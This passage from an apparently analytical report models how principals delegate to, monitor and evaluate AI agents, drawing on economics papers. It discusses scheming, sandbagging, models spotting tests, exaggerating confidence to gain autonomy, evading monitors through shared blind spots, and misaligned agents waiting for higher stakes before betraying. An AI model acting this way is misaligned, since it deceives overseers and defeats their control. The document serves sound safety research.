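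Velasevic and colleagues calculated contracts from the leaderboard's figures for 50 coding tasks. One contract, designed to make a supplier prefer Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would also deter it from using any other Claude model listed. In an artificial example, however, deterring the use of one cheap model did not guarantee deterring the use of another that was less accurate and more expensive. No supplier worked under these contracts. The conditions also do not ensure that the supplier covers its costs, so a real supplier might refuse to sign.

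### Checking less as trust grows

People often check a partner's work less after a run of good results. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, define trust as this reduction in monitoring, which lets researchers observe trust without knowing what goes on inside the agent. They use evolutionary game theory, which studies populations whose members tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

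In the model, pairs of players meet for 50 rounds on average, and each player cooperates or defects in each round. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point, and if both defect, they earn nothing. A player who defects against a cooperator earns up to 2. A player can find out whether its partner cooperated only by giving up some points, 0.25 in the main examples.

| Strategy | Behaviour | Monitoring |
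|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates in every round | Never |
| Always defect | Defects in every round | Never |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies the partner's last action | Every round |
| Trust-based cooperation | Plays tit-for-tat until the partner's cooperations outnumber its defections by three, then cooperates unless it catches a defection | Every round at first, then one round in four |
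| Trust-based defection | Cooperates until it reaches the same threshold, then always defects | Only until the threshold |

The results depend on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, tit-for-tat becomes less common as monitoring takes more from a player's payoff. Trust-based cooperation is the most common strategy when that loss is intermediate. When the loss is high, most players always defect, but the two trust-based strategies still raise the level of cooperation. In the stag hunt, where a player does best by cooperating if its partner does, these two strategies make little difference unless players sometimes make mistakes. Two tit-for-tat players can fall into retaliation after one mistaken defection, whereas a trusting player will often not notice it. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust helps most when players make mistakes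 in 2% to 3% of rounds.

Trust-based defection is a strategy that exploits a partner's trust. Perret and colleagues liken it to scheming, in which an AI system appears to share its developers' goals during training and pursues others once the developers stop watching closely. Their formulas show why the strategy does not take over. If the trusting partner checks one round in four, the defector gets about four rounds of defection, worth at most 8 in total, and then earns nothing. Cooperating over the remaining 47 rounds would have earned it about 47, less any monitoring costs. If the partner checks only one round in 25, the defector gets about 21 rounds, worth up to 43, and exploitation is almost as profitable as cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell when partners checked this rarely.

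This reassurance depends on every round having the same stakes. If one late round offered a gain of 50, defecting would be worthwhile even if the partner always checked afterwards. Perret and colleagues also fix the trust threshold and the rate of checking in advance, and assume that a player who loses trust can never regain it. They suggest calibrating the model to AI control experiments.

Varas and colleagues' constant rate of inspection can be reconciled with the idea that inspections should fall as trust grows, because a good record is evidence of different things in the two cases. A good record can show that a partner would cooperate anyway and so needs less checking. But the agent in the worked example works only because of the inspections, so its good record shows only that they are working. If the principal cut them from 61% to 10% after a hundred good results and still paid 14.1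 for a success, the agent would start to coast.

### A weak monitor for a stronger agent

People can save time by inspecting less or by handing inspections to another AI system. That monitor may be less capable than the agent it checks, and it may have biases of its own. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies how much power to give such a monitor.

In their model, an AI agent chooses a number, such as the share of a budget to spend. The right number *θ* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the agent learns it. The human wants the agent to choose *θ*, but the agent prefers *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. The monitor can see *b*, perhaps by reading the agent's reasoning, but not *θ*. It prefers *θ* + *w*, where *w* is its own bias. Each party's loss is the square of the gap between the agent's choice and the number that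 party prefers.

The human can give the monitor one of three powers. The monitor can grant or refuse the agent permission to act, with a default choice of ½ after a refusal. It can restrict the agent to a set of allowed choices, as software does when it limits the tools an agent may use. Or it can set the agent's rewards, as when one model's feedback helps train another. The table gives the human's expected loss when the monitor's bias is 0.1 and the agent's is either 0 or 0.3.

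| Monitor's power | If the agent has no bias | Human's loss | If the agent's bias is 0.3 | Human's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Approves | 0 | Approves | 0.09 |
| Set of allowed choices | Requires at least 0.2 | 0.003 | Allows at most 0.9 | 0.063 |
| Rewards | Adds 0.2 per unit | 0.01 | Subtracts 0.4 per unit | 0.01 |

A monitor that controls rewards can remove the agent's bias completely, but it substitutes its own bias, so the agent always chooses *θ* + 0.1. A monitor that controls only permission has little effect, good or bad. It approves the biased agent even though the human would slightly prefer the default, which has a loss of 0.083.

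The best choice therefore depends on how likely the agent is to be biased. With these numbers, the human should let the monitor control permission if that probability is below about 9%, the set of allowed choices if it is between 9% and 12%, and rewards if it is above 12%. The human should also give a more biased monitor less power.

Bergemann and colleagues then show that the human can do better by choosing which rewards the monitor may select from. The monitor reports the agent's bias, and each report leads to a fixed reward schedule that exactly cancels a bias of that size. If the report is true, the agent chooses *θ* and the human loses nothing. But a monitor with a bias of 0.1 would rather report 0.2 when the agent's bias is 0.3, because the agent then chooses *θ* + 0.1.

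The human prevents this by adding two choices far outside the normal range, such as 1.8 and −0.8, and setting their rewards so that the agent takes one only if the monitor has misreported. If the monitor understates the bias by 0.1, the agent chooses *θ* + 0.1 when *θ* is below 0.9, as the monitor wants, but jumps to 1.8 when *θ* is higher. Misreporting therefore raises the monitor's expected loss from 0.01 to 0.056, so the monitor tells the truth. The human needs to know only an upper limit on the size of the monitor's bias.

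The result depends on strong assumptions. The monitor must know the agent's bias exactly. If it misread the bias by 0.02 in either direction, the agent would sometimes make an extreme choice, and the human would lose 0.0135 on average, more than the 0.0104 the human would lose if the same monitor set rewards freely. The extreme choices must also be available to the agent, so a firm would have to leave something harmful within its reach to keep the monitor honest. The monitor must dislike those choices as much as the human does, which rules out a monitor colluding with the agent. And the agent must respond precisely to rewards, which is more plausible for a model in training than for a deployed one. Bergemann and colleagues add that their framework is static, whereas a real designer would revise the rules after seeing how the agent behaved.

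### Supervisors that share the agent's mistakes

If the monitor need not be weak, *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) supports using the best one available. In its model, a designer chooses how many AI agents to put on a task and how strongly to reward them. The designer can also employ a supervisory AI agent, which measures the team's output more accurately the more effort it makes and needs its own incentive to make that effort. When agents differ in quality, it is efficient to match the best supervisors with the best workers.

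Ray also finds that the designer should respond to changes in conditions, such as noisier results, by changing the size of the team and keeping the rewards the same. That would be convenient for a firm that can freely start or stop copies of a model. But the proof assumes that AI agents are risk-averse and respond to pay, and Ray acknowledges that the basic model also assumes they are identical. The result is better suited to competing suppliers than to deployed models.

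Matching the best workers with the best supervisors can also lead a firm to use the same model in both roles. Kolt warns that AI monitors may fail in the same ways as the agents they check, and this risk becomes serious when both are the same model.

Random errors by the monitor weaken incentives only slightly. Suppose the principal in the worked example inspects every task with a monitor that misses 10% of coasting, whatever form the coasting takes. The success payment needed to make the agent work rises only from 11.1 to 11.8. But if the agent knows of a shortcut that the monitor never notices, inspection won't deter it from taking that shortcut. The payment has to go back to 25, and the principal has also paid for the inspections. An agent built on the same model as its monitor may be well placed to guess which shortcuts the monitor misses.

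Shared errors also limit the benefit of adding monitors. Two monitors that each miss 10% of faults will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they are copies that overlook the same faults. A different model that misses 20% of faults, independently of the first, would be a better second monitor than a copy, because the pair would miss only 2%. A firm adding a monitor should therefore compare how many faults each possible pair misses together, not only how accurate each monitor is alone.

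A firm can test its monitors by planting known faults in finished work and recording which monitors find them. The test covers only the kinds of fault the firm thought to plant, and an agent trying to hide something would have reason to choose another kind.

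## Agents that hide what they can do

A principal who inspects an agent's work can't see what else the agent could have done. If the principal responds to good results by later demanding more or paying less, the agent has reason to hold back and hide its ability. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*.

Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* traces the idea to accounts of Soviet planning from the 1950s. A factory that met or exceeded its target received a higher one for later years, so its manager had less reason to do well. Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) describes the practice as almost universal in economic planning and models the manager's choice as a trade-off between a reward now and harder targets later. In the running account described earlier, by contrast, every success improved the agent's prospects.

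### Cutting the payment after good results

Suppose a minority of agents in the worked example are more capable than the rest. With effort, which still costs 10, they succeed 99% of the time instead of 90%. Without effort, they succeed half the time, like the other agents. The principal delegates two long batches of tasks, so an agent's success rate in the first batch is good evidence of its ability.

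The principal starts by paying every agent 25 per success. An able agent that always works gains 0.99 × 25 − 10 = 14.75 per task. But a success payment of 10/(0.99 − 0.5) = 20.4 would be enough to get the same effort from it. If the principal cuts the payment to that level for the second batch, the agent's gain falls to 10.2 per task.

The agent can avoid the pay cut by coasting on 18% of the tasks in the first batch, which lowers its success rate to 90%. It still gains 14.3 per task, because coasting saves effort. The principal then takes it for an ordinary agent and keeps paying 25. The table adds up the gains from one task in each batch.

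| What happens | Able agent's total | Principal's total |
|---|---|---|
| The agent shows its ability, and the principal cuts the payment | 25.0 | 153.0 |
| The agent holds back, and the payment stays at 25 | 29.1 | 141.8 |
| The principal promises to keep paying 25, and the agent shows its ability | 29.5 | 148.5 |
| The principal pays an extra 4.1 per task for showing ability, then cuts the payment | 29.1 | 148.9 |

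The principal would like the first outcome, but an agent that expects the cut will hide what it can do, so the principal must either give up the cut or pay for the information.

*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models a planner and a firm that may be productive or unproductive. The planner pays a bonus for each unit of output above a quota and revises the terms after one period. In a single period, a productive firm earns more when the planner thinks it is probably unproductive, because the planner then sets a higher bonus. It therefore wants to look unproductive. The planner may respond by offering a larger bonus in the first period than it would if the relationship lasted only one period, as in the last row of the table.

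Paying for the information is harder if ordinary agents can pass as able ones. In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988), a regulator pays a firm to complete a project in each of two periods. The regulator sees what each project costs, but not how efficient the firm is or how hard it works. An inefficient firm can match the low cost of an efficient one by working harder. If the regulator offered a large reward for low costs, an inefficient firm could work hard for one period, collect the reward and quit before the terms tightened.

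Laffont and Tirole prove that when efficiency can take any value in a range, no first-period scheme will lead every firm to reveal its own. If one did, the regulator would know each firm's efficiency and leave it no profit in the second period. A firm could then let its costs rise to the level of a slightly less efficient firm. This would barely reduce its first-period profit, because a small change near the most profitable choice hardly affects profit, but it would earn the firm a second-period profit roughly proportional to the difference in efficiency. Every firm would want to do this, so the scheme would fail. If the regulator is only slightly uncertain about efficiency at the start, the best scheme leaves many types of firm looking alike.

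### A promise to ignore what one has learned

The ratchet effect disappears from Laffont and Tirole's model if the regulator can commit to later terms. The regulator then does best by offering the same scheme in both periods, whatever the first period reveals. In the worked example, promising to keep paying 25 raises the principal's total from 141.8 to 148.5.

The promise becomes costly to keep once an able agent has shown its ability, because the principal can then save 4.5 per task by cutting the payment. The agent knows this in advance. Laffont and Tirole add that the people who make such promises may not be there to keep them, since one government cannot bind the next. Contracts also rarely describe future tasks or technologies, so someone has discretion to use what the agent has revealed. Laffont and Tirole mention garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock so as not to look too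 productive.

A company that buys AI services faces all these obstacles. Its managers change, and next year's tasks may differ from this year's. It can promise a supplier a fixed price, but promising not to raise its expectations will be harder.

Competition for the agent's work can replace the promise. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports an experiment in which substantial ratchet effects nearly disappeared once there was competition in the labour market, whether conditions favoured firms or workers. If other employers can see a worker's record, the worker has reason to look able. This protects an AI supplier with many possible customers, but not a deployed model, which cannot take its record to another employer.

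### One-sided imitation

An AI system is *sandbagging* when it deliberately underperforms on an evaluation. In Bergemann and colleagues' analysis, a model can hide an ability it has but cannot fake one it lacks, so a more capable model can imitate any less capable one, but not the reverse. Laffont and Tirole's firms do not have this asymmetry.

This makes the last row of the table more practical than it was for the regulator. If only an able agent can succeed 99% of the time, an ordinary agent cannot collect the extra payment and quit. But the asymmetry depends on the quality of the test, because a model that has seen the answers or found a flaw in the scoring may pass without having the ability.

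Besides formal tests, Bergemann and colleagues count as evidence of this kind a model's behaviour in training, its record during a trial deployment and its answers to questions about itself, all of which can affect what the model is later allowed to do. They cite experiments in which models underperformed when told that a high score would lead to restrictions, and others in which models distinguished tests from real use with accuracy well above chance. These experiments show that the necessary behaviour exists, but not how common it is in ordinary evaluations.

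If developers retrain or withdraw models whenever they detect a problem, the models that remain will include those whose problems they missed. Repeated selection could therefore favour concealment even if no model understands its situation or plans to hide anything.

### When evaluation can tell models apart

Whether a developer can learn anything from a model that might sandbag depends on how the developer would use the answer. Bergemann and colleagues show this with the setting they used to study weak monitors, where the right choice *θ* lies between 0 and 1 and an AI with bias *b* prefers *θ* + *b*. In this version, the AI's ability determines the highest number it can choose. The human caps the numbers it may choose, and this cap could represent a spending limit or a level of access to tools. The human knows how bias generally varies with ability, but not how able this model is.

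If the human knew the model's ability, the best cap would be 1 − *b*, or the limit of the model's ability if that is lower. Raising the cap helps when *θ* lies above it, which is a range of width 1 − cap. It hurts when *θ* lies below the cap but the biased model would still choose the cap, which is a range of width *b*. The two effects balance when the widths are equal, so a more biased model should have a lower cap.

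Suppose a model is equally likely to be a weaker one that can choose up to 0.8 or a stronger one that can choose up to 1. The table compares two cases, with the weaker model's number first in each pair.

| | Biases | Best caps if ability is known | Best caps if the model may sandbag | Human's loss with a single cap | Human's loss with evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model is less biased | 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.047 | 0.042 |
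| Stronger model is more biased | 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.71 for both | 0.047 | 0.047 |

When the stronger model is less biased than the weaker one, the human wants to give it more freedom. The stronger model would lose that freedom by underperforming, and the weaker model cannot gain it because it cannot pass the harder test. The human therefore does as well as if they had known the model's ability from the start.

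When the stronger model is more biased, the human would like to cap it at 0.6. But it can underperform and receive the cap of 0.8 meant for the weaker model. The human can prevent this only by making the weaker model's cap no higher than the stronger one's. The best way is to give both the same cap, which makes evaluating the model futile. Bergemann and colleagues also consider a bias that rises with ability and then falls. The best policy then gives models of intermediate ability a common cap and gives more freedom to very capable ones, which can prove their ability.

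Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have policies that make deployment depend on evaluated capability, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. If those safeguards leave a capable model with less freedom than a weaker one, and the model's behaviour responds to that difference, the policy rewards hiding ability, or sandbagging. Better grading will not help, because the grader can score only what the model shows. The developer would have to uncover the ability another way. Bergemann and colleagues mention adding a small amount of noise to the model, which can bring out abilities it was suppressing.

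The human in this model must know whether more capable systems tend to be more biased or less. No developer knows this with any confidence, and a developer that guesses wrong may rely on test scores where they are least informative.

### Collecting evidence and acting on it

Tian separates how much an evaluation measures from how much the designer uses the result. An agent of ability *η* chooses its performance *a* on an evaluation. It cannot perform above its ability, and performing below it reduces its payoff by (*η* − *a*)²/2. The evaluation always measures *a* exactly. With probability *ω* the designer uses the score, and the agent's chance of deployment then falls by *ν* for each unit of performance. Otherwise the score has no effect. The agent values deployment at *B* and discounts the future by *δ*.

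For each further unit it holds back, the agent gains *δBων* in expected future deployment and loses *η* − *a*. It therefore chooses

*a* = *η* − *δBων*,

or zero if this is negative. Take an agent with an ability of 0.8, a discount factor of 0.9, a deployment value of 1 and a sensitivity *ν* of 0.4. If the designer never uses the score, the agent performs at 0.8. If the designer uses half of the scores, performance falls to 0.62, and if it uses all of them, to 0.44. The test is equally accurate each time, but the agent has more reason to do badly on it.

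A designer who knew all these values could recover an agent's ability by adding 0.36 to any score above zero. Agents with an ability of 0.36 or less would all score zero, so the designer could not tell them apart. In practice, the designer is unlikely to know how much a given model's behaviour responds to future deployment. A score of 0.44 could come from an agent of ability 0.8 that values deployment at 1, or from an agent of ability 0.44 that does not value it at all.

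In Tian's framework, more accurate measurement never hurts the designer, who can ignore the results, but acting on them can, because the response changes the behaviour that produces the next score. However, an evaluation that never affects deployment is of little use as a safeguard, and we can hardly expect a developer that found a dangerous ability to ignore it. A promise to use only half of the scores is also as tempting to break as the promise to keep paying 25.

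It may be easier to change what the score affects. If a high score led the developer to strengthen its defences elsewhere without changing deployment, *ν* would be zero and the agent would perform at its full ability of 0.8. If a high score led to more deployment, the agent would want to exceed its ability but could not, so it would again perform at 0.8. Evaluation worked for the same reason when the stronger model was less biased.

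### Learning about an agent that does not hide

A principal can learn much more from an agent that ignores how its behaviour will affect later terms. *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a principal that knows how actions lead to results and an agent with mistaken beliefs about this. The agent chooses whatever looks best under its own beliefs. The principal can pay only according to results, but it sees the agent's actions and infers those beliefs from them.

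Suppose an agent in the worked example wrongly believes that coasting succeeds only 30% of the time. It will work for a success payment of 10/(0.9 − 0.3) = 16.7, so the principal expects to pay 15 per task instead of 22.5. Yılmaz and colleagues find a similar effect in their simulations, where the principal promises larger payments to an agent with mistaken beliefs but actually pays less and gains more. The agent receives less than it expected.

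Their principal starts with a list of 300 possible sets of beliefs and considers each equally likely. In each round it draws one according to its current probabilities, offers the cheapest contract that would suit an agent with those beliefs, and updates the probabilities after seeing what the agent does. It can't learn about the agent's beliefs from results alone, because results follow the true probabilities. Each experiment ran for 200 rounds and was averaged over 20 trials.

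When each round had three steps and the agent's true beliefs were on the principal's list of candidates, the principal settled on them. With only one step per round, it sometimes failed, because the agent rarely reached some situations and several sets of beliefs predicted the same behaviour everywhere else. When the true beliefs were not on the list, the principal could not settle on one answer, though it lost less if the list included many close approximations. Small errors about the agent's beliefs could still cause large losses.

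The method would fail if the agent took future payments into account. Suppose the principal tests the agent in the example by offering 20. If the agent works, the principal learns that it can pay less than 25 and will eventually offer 16.7. By its own estimate, the agent loses 2 by coasting on this task, but if coasting convinces the principal to pay 25 from then on, the agent expects to gain 7.5 more on every later task. Yılmaz and colleagues assume that the agent never reasons this way. That assumption is more plausible for a fixed model that treats each task separately than for a supplier or for a model that keeps notes on how its principal responds.

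### When confidence brings autonomy

Agents have the opposite incentive when the principal lets them act alone only if they report enough confidence. For example, a coding agent might have to report at least 70% confidence before it can change a program without approval. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves that such an agent cannot always do three things at once: choose the most useful action, report its confidence accurately and act without asking for approval.

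An agent that must ask permission when its reported confidence is below a threshold cannot always choose the best action, report its confidence honestly and act without asking. This follows almost directly from the rule, since an honest agent with 60% confidence does not meet a 70% threshold. The agent can always do two of the three. It can choose the best action and report honestly, but ask for permission on hard tasks. It can choose the best action and go ahead without asking, but overstate its confidence. Or it can report honestly and go ahead, but choose a safer, less useful action that it is confident about. The result on how far the agent will exaggerate is more informative than this impossibility.

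In the model, the agent's accuracy score falls on average by the square of the gap between its reported confidence and its true chance of success. The agent also receives a reward for acting alone. Suppose that reward is worth 0.04 on the same scale. Claiming 70% when the true figure is 60% lowers the agent's score by only 0.01, so it exaggerates. It will do so whenever its true chance is within 20 percentage points of the 70% threshold for acting alone. As a result, it acts alone even on tasks with only a 50% chance of success.

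The principal can correct for this by raising the threshold to 90%. An agent whose true chance of success is at least 70% will then claim at least 90%, while an agent below 70% would lose more by exaggerating than it would gain from approval. The principal approves exactly the tasks it wanted to approve, but it can no longer treat the reported confidence as the agent's true estimate. The correction would fail if acting alone were worth 0.16 to the agent, because an agent with a true chance of 60% would then claim to be certain, and no threshold could screen it out.

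A test can disprove an agent's claim that it can do a task, but a single failure does not disprove a claim that it is 90% likely to succeed. The principal has to compare claims with results over many tasks. By a formula from Lovén and colleagues, about 150 tasks are enough to detect an exaggeration of 20 percentage points with error rates of 5%, and about 600 are enough to detect one of 10 points. Some misreporting would still pass this check. Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time on half of its tasks and 65% on the rest, but reports 80% for all of them. Its claims match its results on average, but they do not help the principal decide which tasks to approve.

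Lovén and colleagues propose two arrangements that preserve honest reports at the cost of some autonomy:

- The principal commits the agent to passing hard tasks to a trusted person or a more capable system. Something must enforce this commitment, because the agent would still gain by exaggerating.
- A separate critic reports the confidence, and its training rewards only accuracy. The critic gains nothing from approval and so has no reason to exaggerate, but it must know as much about the agent's chance of success as the agent does.

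They also tested their predictions under 540 combinations of settings by generating several answers from a language model and selecting the highest-scoring one. The results supported all five of their hypotheses, and they repeated the experiment with two more families of models. Selecting answers this way imitates the pressure that training puts on a model, but it does not show that a deployed model exaggerates to gain autonomy.

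## Giving larger tasks to an agent whose aims are unknown

An agent cannot pass a fair test of an ability it lacks, so passing is good evidence of ability. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of good aims, because a misaligned agent (one whose aims conflict with the principal's) can usually behave as a well-meaning agent would, and has reason to while it expects a better opportunity to pursue its own aims later. A principal that plans to delegate larger tasks over time needs to know what it can infer from a good record and how fast it can raise the stakes.

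### Cashing in on a reputation

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models a party who must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. Only actions can communicate reliability in these models. People become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information or doing useful work, and they can benefit from building this reputation even without a binding contract. Sobel also describes situations in which they benefit from exploiting it. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how actors manage and exploit secret sources of intelligence, observe that trust-building typically comes before exploitation.

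Both outcomes can occur in the worked example, where the agent earns a rent of 12.5 on each task. Suppose its discount factor is 0.9, and that on any task it could give up the rent and misuse its access for a one-off gain of *G*, after which the principal would never employ it again. Behaving well now and betraying the principal on the next task is worth 12.5 + 0.9*G*, which is more than the *G* from betraying now if *G* is below 125. If the relationship is endless and *G* is always below 125, the agent never betrays the principal.

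If both sides know which task will be the last, the same agent behaves well until then and betrays the principal on the last task if it gains more than 12.5 by doing so. With *G* at 50 and a hundred tasks, it would betray the principal after 99 good results. The record of those results would be accurate, but it would cover only tasks on which the agent had more to lose.

### Starting small

The principal can limit its losses by making the first tasks small. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 1999) studies partners who are unsure of each other's intentions. They jointly set the stakes, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. In the best equilibria, the partners generally start small and raise the stakes over time, and the good and bad types separate quickly. Good types can cooperate however pessimistic the partners are at first, presumably because they can always find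 starting stakes small enough to risk.

Delegation to an AI agent is closer to a later version of the model, from *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022). In each period, a principal chooses the size of a project and the agent then cooperates or betrays. Both parties' payoffs in that period scale with the size of the project.

A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, gives arms-reduction treaties as an example. Countries rarely make a huge agreement quickly, because it would be disastrous for a country that complied if the other cheated. They usually agree on a small set of issues first and add more in later phases. According to the summary, this also helps to sort partners, because a party that would not benefit from long-term cooperation may cheat while the stakes are still low.

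Starting small can also do the opposite and make a bad agent behave well for a time. *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction* analyses a three-period game in which the agent is either good or bad. If the stakes start high, the future matters too little for the agent to care about its reputation, so it takes what it can immediately. A principal with a low opinion of the agent would then not hire it. The principal does best to start small and raise the stakes gradually, so that the agent has a reputation worth protecting.

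Whether a bad agent cheats early or waits depends on how fast the stakes grow. If they grow slowly, it has little to gain by waiting and may as well cheat now, but if they grow quickly, it will behave well now and cheat later, when more is at stake. In an experiment by Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, people played a prisoner's dilemma twice. Starting small increased cooperation when the stakes were larger in the second round than in the first, but not too much larger. Players who could set the stakes learned to start small, and they gained more from it than players who were assigned the same stakes. This is evidence about people, who may care about fairness or enjoy cooperating.

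### A limit on growth

The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from any of these papers. A misaligned agent can betray the principal once. It then gains the whole current stake, and the principal never employs it again. Until then, it neither gains nor loses by behaving well. The stakes grow by a factor of *g* each period, and the agent's discount factor is *δ*. If the agent has not yet betrayed the principal, monitoring exposes it with probability *m* each period, and an exposed agent gets nothing.

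If the stake is now *S*, betraying the principal today gains the agent *S*. Waiting one period gains it *gS* if monitoring has not exposed it by then, which is worth *δ*(1 − *m*)*gS* today. The agent therefore prefers to wait if

*δ*(1 − *m*)*g* > 1.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and no monitoring, the stakes can grow by up to 11% a period without making it worthwhile for a misaligned agent to wait for larger tasks before defecting. If monitoring has a 20% chance of exposing a misaligned agent each period, the stakes can grow by up to 39%.

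| Agent's discount factor | No monitoring | 5% chance of exposure each period | 20% chance of exposure each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 111% | 150% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 17% | 39% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 6% | 26% |
| 1 | 0% | 5% | 25% |

An agent that does not discount the future will wait for any increase, however small, unless monitoring might expose it. The limit then depends only on the monitoring and equals *m*/(1 − *m*). This case may matter for AI because a deployed model directed at some result in the world might give that result the same weight in any year, even if a successor achieved it, whereas a person who plans to defraud an employer grows older and may want the money soon.

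The periods in this calculation are units of time, not tasks. If an AI agent completes a hundred tasks a month and its discount factor is 0.9 per month, the stakes can grow by only about 11% a month without monitoring, or about 0.1% per task. A firm that doubled the agent's spending limit after every hundred successful tasks would be raising it far faster than 11% a month, and a misaligned agent would prefer to wait.

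METR estimates that AI agents' time horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, which is growth of about 27% a month. If a firm let the stakes grow at this rate, and the agent's discount factor was 0.9 per month, monitoring would need at least a 12% chance each month of exposing a misaligned agent. If the agent did not discount the future, monitoring would need at least a 21% chance.

The limit changes if the agent gains or loses by behaving well. If the agent earned 5% of the stake in each period of good behaviour, it would have more reason to stay, and the limit without monitoring would fall from 11% to about 6%. If good behaviour cost it 10% of the stake, the limit would rise to 22%. The calculation also assumes that the principal notices a betrayal. An agent whose small thefts go undetected can steal in every period and need not wait for a large one.

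A supplier may run copies of the same model for many customers. If the copies would all turn against their users at the same moment, the relevant stake is the total across customers. If each customer's stake grows by 11% a month and the number of customers grows by 20%, the total grows by 33% a month, even though every customer has kept to the limit.

### Monitoring an agent that has done nothing wrong

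The inspections in earlier sections were designed to detect poor work. A misaligned agent that is waiting for a larger stake does good work in the meantime, so *m* is zero however thoroughly the principal inspects that work. The principal has to find out what the agent would do with a larger stake, perhaps by reading its reasoning or offering it a fake opportunity to misbehave.

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, describe a 2024 proposal by Chen and colleagues in which the principal tests the AI with false opportunities, without telling it whether a task is real. If the AI has imperfect recall and the principal can run enough tests, the principal can do as well as if it knew the AI's aims. Misaligned systems either eventually misbehave or keep behaving well to avoid detection.

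The growth limit applies only if the false opportunity looks as valuable as the real one the agent is waiting for. An agent that expects to control a budget of $1 million in a year will probably ignore a test in which it could steal $1,000. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance each month of receiving a false opportunity of the right size. If it always acts on these opportunities, *m* is 0.2. If it recognises half of them as tests and ignores those, *m* is 0.1, and the growth limit for a discount factor of 0.9 falls from 39% to 23%. As models get better at telling tests from real use, the stakes must grow more slowly or the tests must become more frequent.

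### What slow growth costs

Most of the loss from a slow schedule occurs when the agent is aligned and could have started on full-size tasks at once. Suppose the agent does one task each period, and a full-size task is the one in the worked example, from which the principal expects 67.5. If the principal starts at 1% of full size and increases the size by 11% a period, the agent needs 44 periods to reach full size. Over those periods, the principal loses as much as if it had skipped about 35 full-size tasks. With growth of 39%, the agent needs 15 periods, and the principal loses the equivalent of about 11.5 full-size tasks.

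If each period is a month, the slower schedule takes nearly four years. The supplier will probably replace the model before then, and the old model's record is weak evidence of the new one's aims.

The principal can shorten the schedule by starting with a larger task. Suppose the principal believes the agent has a 10% chance of being misaligned. The principal would lose 10,000 if betrayed on a full-size task and proportionately less on a smaller one. Because the stakes grow too slowly to make waiting worthwhile, a misaligned agent betrays the principal on the first task. The table gives the principal's expected losses, excluding monitoring costs.

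| Size of first task | Loss from betrayal | Loss from delay, 11% growth | Total, 11% growth | Total, 39% growth with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 2,115 | 2,125 | 707 |
| 10% | 100 | 836 | 936 | 385 |
| 50% | 500 | 127 | 627 | 551 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Without monitoring, starting at 1% of full size loses the principal more than twice as much as trusting the agent completely from the beginning. Starting at half size loses the least of the four options. If a betrayal on a full-size task caused a loss of 100,000, starting at 10% would lose the least. Monitoring makes smaller starting sizes worthwhile because the principal can recover from them sooner.

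The schedule works only if the principal sticks to it. If every misaligned agent betrays the principal on the first task, one good result proves that the agent is aligned, and the principal will then want to move to full-size tasks at once. But a misaligned agent that expects this will behave well once, because waiting one period means giving up 1% of the full stake today for all of it tomorrow, which is worth 90% of the full stake today. The principal must therefore keep increasing the stakes slowly even after it has nothing left to learn. In Watson's model with commitment, agents separate quickly. Watson contrasts this with the result under a strong renegotiation condition, which *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) analyses.

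### What a good record proves

The principal does not know a misaligned agent's discount factor, so it cannot be sure that it is raising the stakes slowly enough. Suppose that 10 of every 100 agents are misaligned, five with a discount factor of 0.8 and five with a discount factor of 0.99. If the stakes grow by 11% a period without monitoring, the five impatient agents betray the principal on the first task, while the five patient ones wait. After one good result, the chance that an agent is misaligned drops from 10% to 5.3%.

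It stays at 5.3% after forty more good results, because all the remaining agents, aligned or not, behave the same way. By then the stake is 68 times as large. The early results ruled out the misaligned agents that would have done the least damage. The later ones gave the principal no evidence about aims, though they may have been good evidence of competence, which is one reason a long record can seem more reassuring than it should.

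With monitoring, a clean record keeps becoming stronger evidence that an agent is aligned. If monitoring exposes each waiting agent with a probability *m* of 5% per period, the chance that an agent with a clean record is misaligned falls to about 0.7% after forty periods. But the principal's expected loss from a betrayal grows about ninefold over the same time, because the stake grows faster than the probability falls. To keep the expected loss roughly constant, the principal would have to limit the stake's growth to *m*/(1 − *m*), or about 5%, per period. The same limit applies to an agent that does not discount the future, so a cautious principal could use it without guessing how patient the agent is.

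### Delay that saves rent

Tian gives a different reason for increasing an agent's authority gradually. In Tian's model of *staged autonomy*, the designer chooses how much control *q* to give an AI agent in each period. The agent has a private type *η*, which is the value it places on control and is related to its capability. It also chooses *a*, the rate at which it uses its control. Apart from payments between them, the agent's payoff in each period is

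*ηq* − (*γ*/2)(*a* − *ā*)²,

and the designer's is

*βqa* − *q*²/2.

The agent prefers to use its control at the rate *ā*, and *γ* measures how much it dislikes departing from that rate. *β* measures how much the designer benefits from the control the agent uses, but granting control lowers the designer's payoff by *q*²/2.

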